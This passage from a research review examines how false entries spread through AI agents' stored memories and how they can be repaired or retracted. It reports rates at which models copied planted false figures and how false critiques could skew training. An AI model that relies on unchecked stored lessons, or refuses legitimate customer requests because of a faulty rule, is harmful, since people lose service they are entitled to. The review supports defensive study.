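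With five models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, 173 of 220 runs ended with mostly false entries in the store, 39 ended with few false entries, and 8 ended in between. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight entries the model retrieved were false. In one run it still gave the true figure, and the store ended 6.9% false, while in the other it copied the false figure, and the store ended 99.4% false. The problem also occurred with more capable models. In a group of then-frontier models, 85% of runs ended with mostly false entries, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

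Early corrections helped more than late ones. The researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with verified true ones. Without any of these, 47% of runs in this smaller test ended mostly false. The figure was 40% when the true entries came last, 33% when they were spread out and 20% when they came first. A true entry changes the false share f of a store with n entries to

f × n ÷ (n + 1)

This lowers the false share by about 9% with 10 entries, but by only 0.6% with 159. The three schedules ranked in the same order in a larger test with 220 runs of each.

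A safeguard that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority backfired in stores that started mostly false. It blocked corrections, and every model's store ended about 99.3% false. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers partly avoid this problem because they check a new lesson against the task's rules and records, not just the agent's existing beliefs.

The results depend on how the agent retrieves entries. When 10% of the store was false at the start of a test, 53% of runs went bad with random retrieval but only 3% with retrieval by similarity. When 90% was false at the start, retrieval by similarity did slightly worse than random retrieval. The models also had no way to check the invented figure. When every entry gave the same false answer about a real capital city, the models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. An airline agent can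 check a lesson against the policy, so its errors may disappear more often if it does check.

### Repairing a stored lesson

When a lesson has already done harm, the developer needs to know whether its content is wrong or whether the agent used it in the wrong situation. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, propose a system called DiscernMem that separates the two. After a task q, it runs the task again with only the lesson m, and once more with no lessons at all. The effect of the lesson is

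Δ = score(q, m) − score(q, no lessons)

If Δ is negative, a model checks whether the situation matched the lesson's conditions. If it did not, the system adds an exception and leaves the lesson's text alone. If it did, the model compares the two runs, and the system rewrites the lesson only if the model finds a specific defect, such as a missing step. The system then tests the new version on the task that exposed the problem, up to two earlier tasks that the lesson is known to handle well, and one related task. On each task, the new version must score at least as well as both the old lesson and no lesson, within a small tolerance.

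The lesson "refuse every change to a basic economy ticket" would hurt a customer who wants a cabin upgrade, and the comparison would reveal this. The system could then add an exception for upgrades and keep the refusal for flight changes. The lesson "ask the customer to confirm" is harder to repair because it would usually make no difference to the score. The system might eventually drop it as useless, but it would never find the missing fare check.

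On each of three multi-agent systems using Qwen3-4B, the method's average score was 0.5 to 4.3 points higher than the best alternative's. Accepting repairs without testing them lowered scores by 2.8 points on planning tasks and 1.9 on programming tasks. Choosing and showing lessons without considering their conditions and owners lowered scores by 1.8 and 1.2 points.

Replay requires a task that the system can repeat and score automatically, so a live booking would need a simulator. DiscernMem also evaluates each lesson alone, although some lessons may help only in combination. It only adds exceptions, so one that is too broad stays in place even if later runs contradict it.

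### Retracting a lesson and its effects

Deleting a lesson does not undo its effects. The agent may already have copied it into summaries, derived other lessons from it, or acted on it. *MemTX* (2026) describes a store that records what each entry came from. When someone revokes an entry, the system also revokes the beliefs that depend on it, sets aside the affected summaries until it can rebuild them, and reverses tool actions where possible. It can trace only the connections that were recorded. If it cannot reverse an action, such as a refund based on a false belief about eligibility, it logs the action as a lasting effect.

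The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) is more selective. It traces what a faulty memory influenced, keeps any conclusion that has independent support, and repeats only the affected steps. It cannot undo outside effects either, so if the airline agent has turned away customers because of a false rule, someone still has to contact them.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found a mechanism for reversing the effects of a bad record in only 27 of 435 works. A simpler alternative is to keep no lessons. The method in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), as Zhu and colleagues describe it, stores the original runs and their outcomes but discards the advice written for each task once it has been used. A misdiagnosis then cannot carry over to later tasks, but the agent has to work out the lesson again every time.

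### False critiques in training

A false critique can do lasting damage if a developer trains on it. Suppose that in step 4 of the airline run, the student gives the booking call a probability of 0.80, the fare lookup 0.15 and a request for confirmation 0.05. A teacher model given the false critique "You did not ask the customer to confirm" assigns the same three actions 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. A student trained to match these numbers would learn to ask for confirmation, which is the wrong action, and would look up the fare rule, the right action, a third as often as before.

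It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Maniparambil and colleagues used critiques of other problems as a placebo, and found that the teacher reacted at the student's errors when it had the right critique instead. A critique plainly about something else may therefore do little damage. But the placebo doesn't test a plausible misdiagnosis of the same step, which is the mistake real critics tend to make.

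Two agent experiments, HINT-SD and HINT, accidentally included many bad critiques. Both methods still improved their agents considerably, so some false critiques are tolerable. Neither result shows how much better the agents would have been without the false critiques.

No experiments appear to have deliberately falsified critiques while training a model's weights. The closest ones corrupt other information. *UniSD* (2026) gave the teacher worked examples and replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in a growing share of them. The two best methods stayed within 0.8 points of their normal accuracy of about 82.5%. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that the teacher only scores the student's own text, so the wrong answer never becomes a direct training target. One of their methods also gives less weight to guidance that changes with the context.

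This robustness may not extend to critiques, because the teachers that Maniparambil and colleagues tested reacted far more to a good critique than to a correct solution. A wrong solution can't do much to mislead a teacher that makes little use of solutions, but a false critique could have more influence, as a good one does.

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, corrupted the verdicts that accompany critiques. Their system rewrites an agent's prompt without changing its weights. A critic model reads a conversation turn by turn, predicts whether it will succeed, and suggests improvements. Another model uses these comments to write new prompts. On a booking and information task, the system raised the average success rate from 42.0% to 61.9%.

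The researchers then reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the outcome verdicts. Performance stayed close to normal up to 40% and declined at 60%. Reversing a share p of the verdicts shrinks the average signal to (1 − 2p) times its original strength. At 40%, only a fifth of the signal is left, yet the prompts improved almost as much as before. The written comments must therefore have come mostly from the conversations, and the researchers confirm that the turn-by-turn feedback does not depend on the outside verdict. The test shows that good critiques can make up for unreliable verdicts, but it doesn't show what happens when the critiques are wrong.

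Until someone runs that experiment, the safest course is to check critiques before training on them. A developer can delete a false rule from a prompt, but removing its effect from the weights usually means retraining an earlier copy of the model without it.
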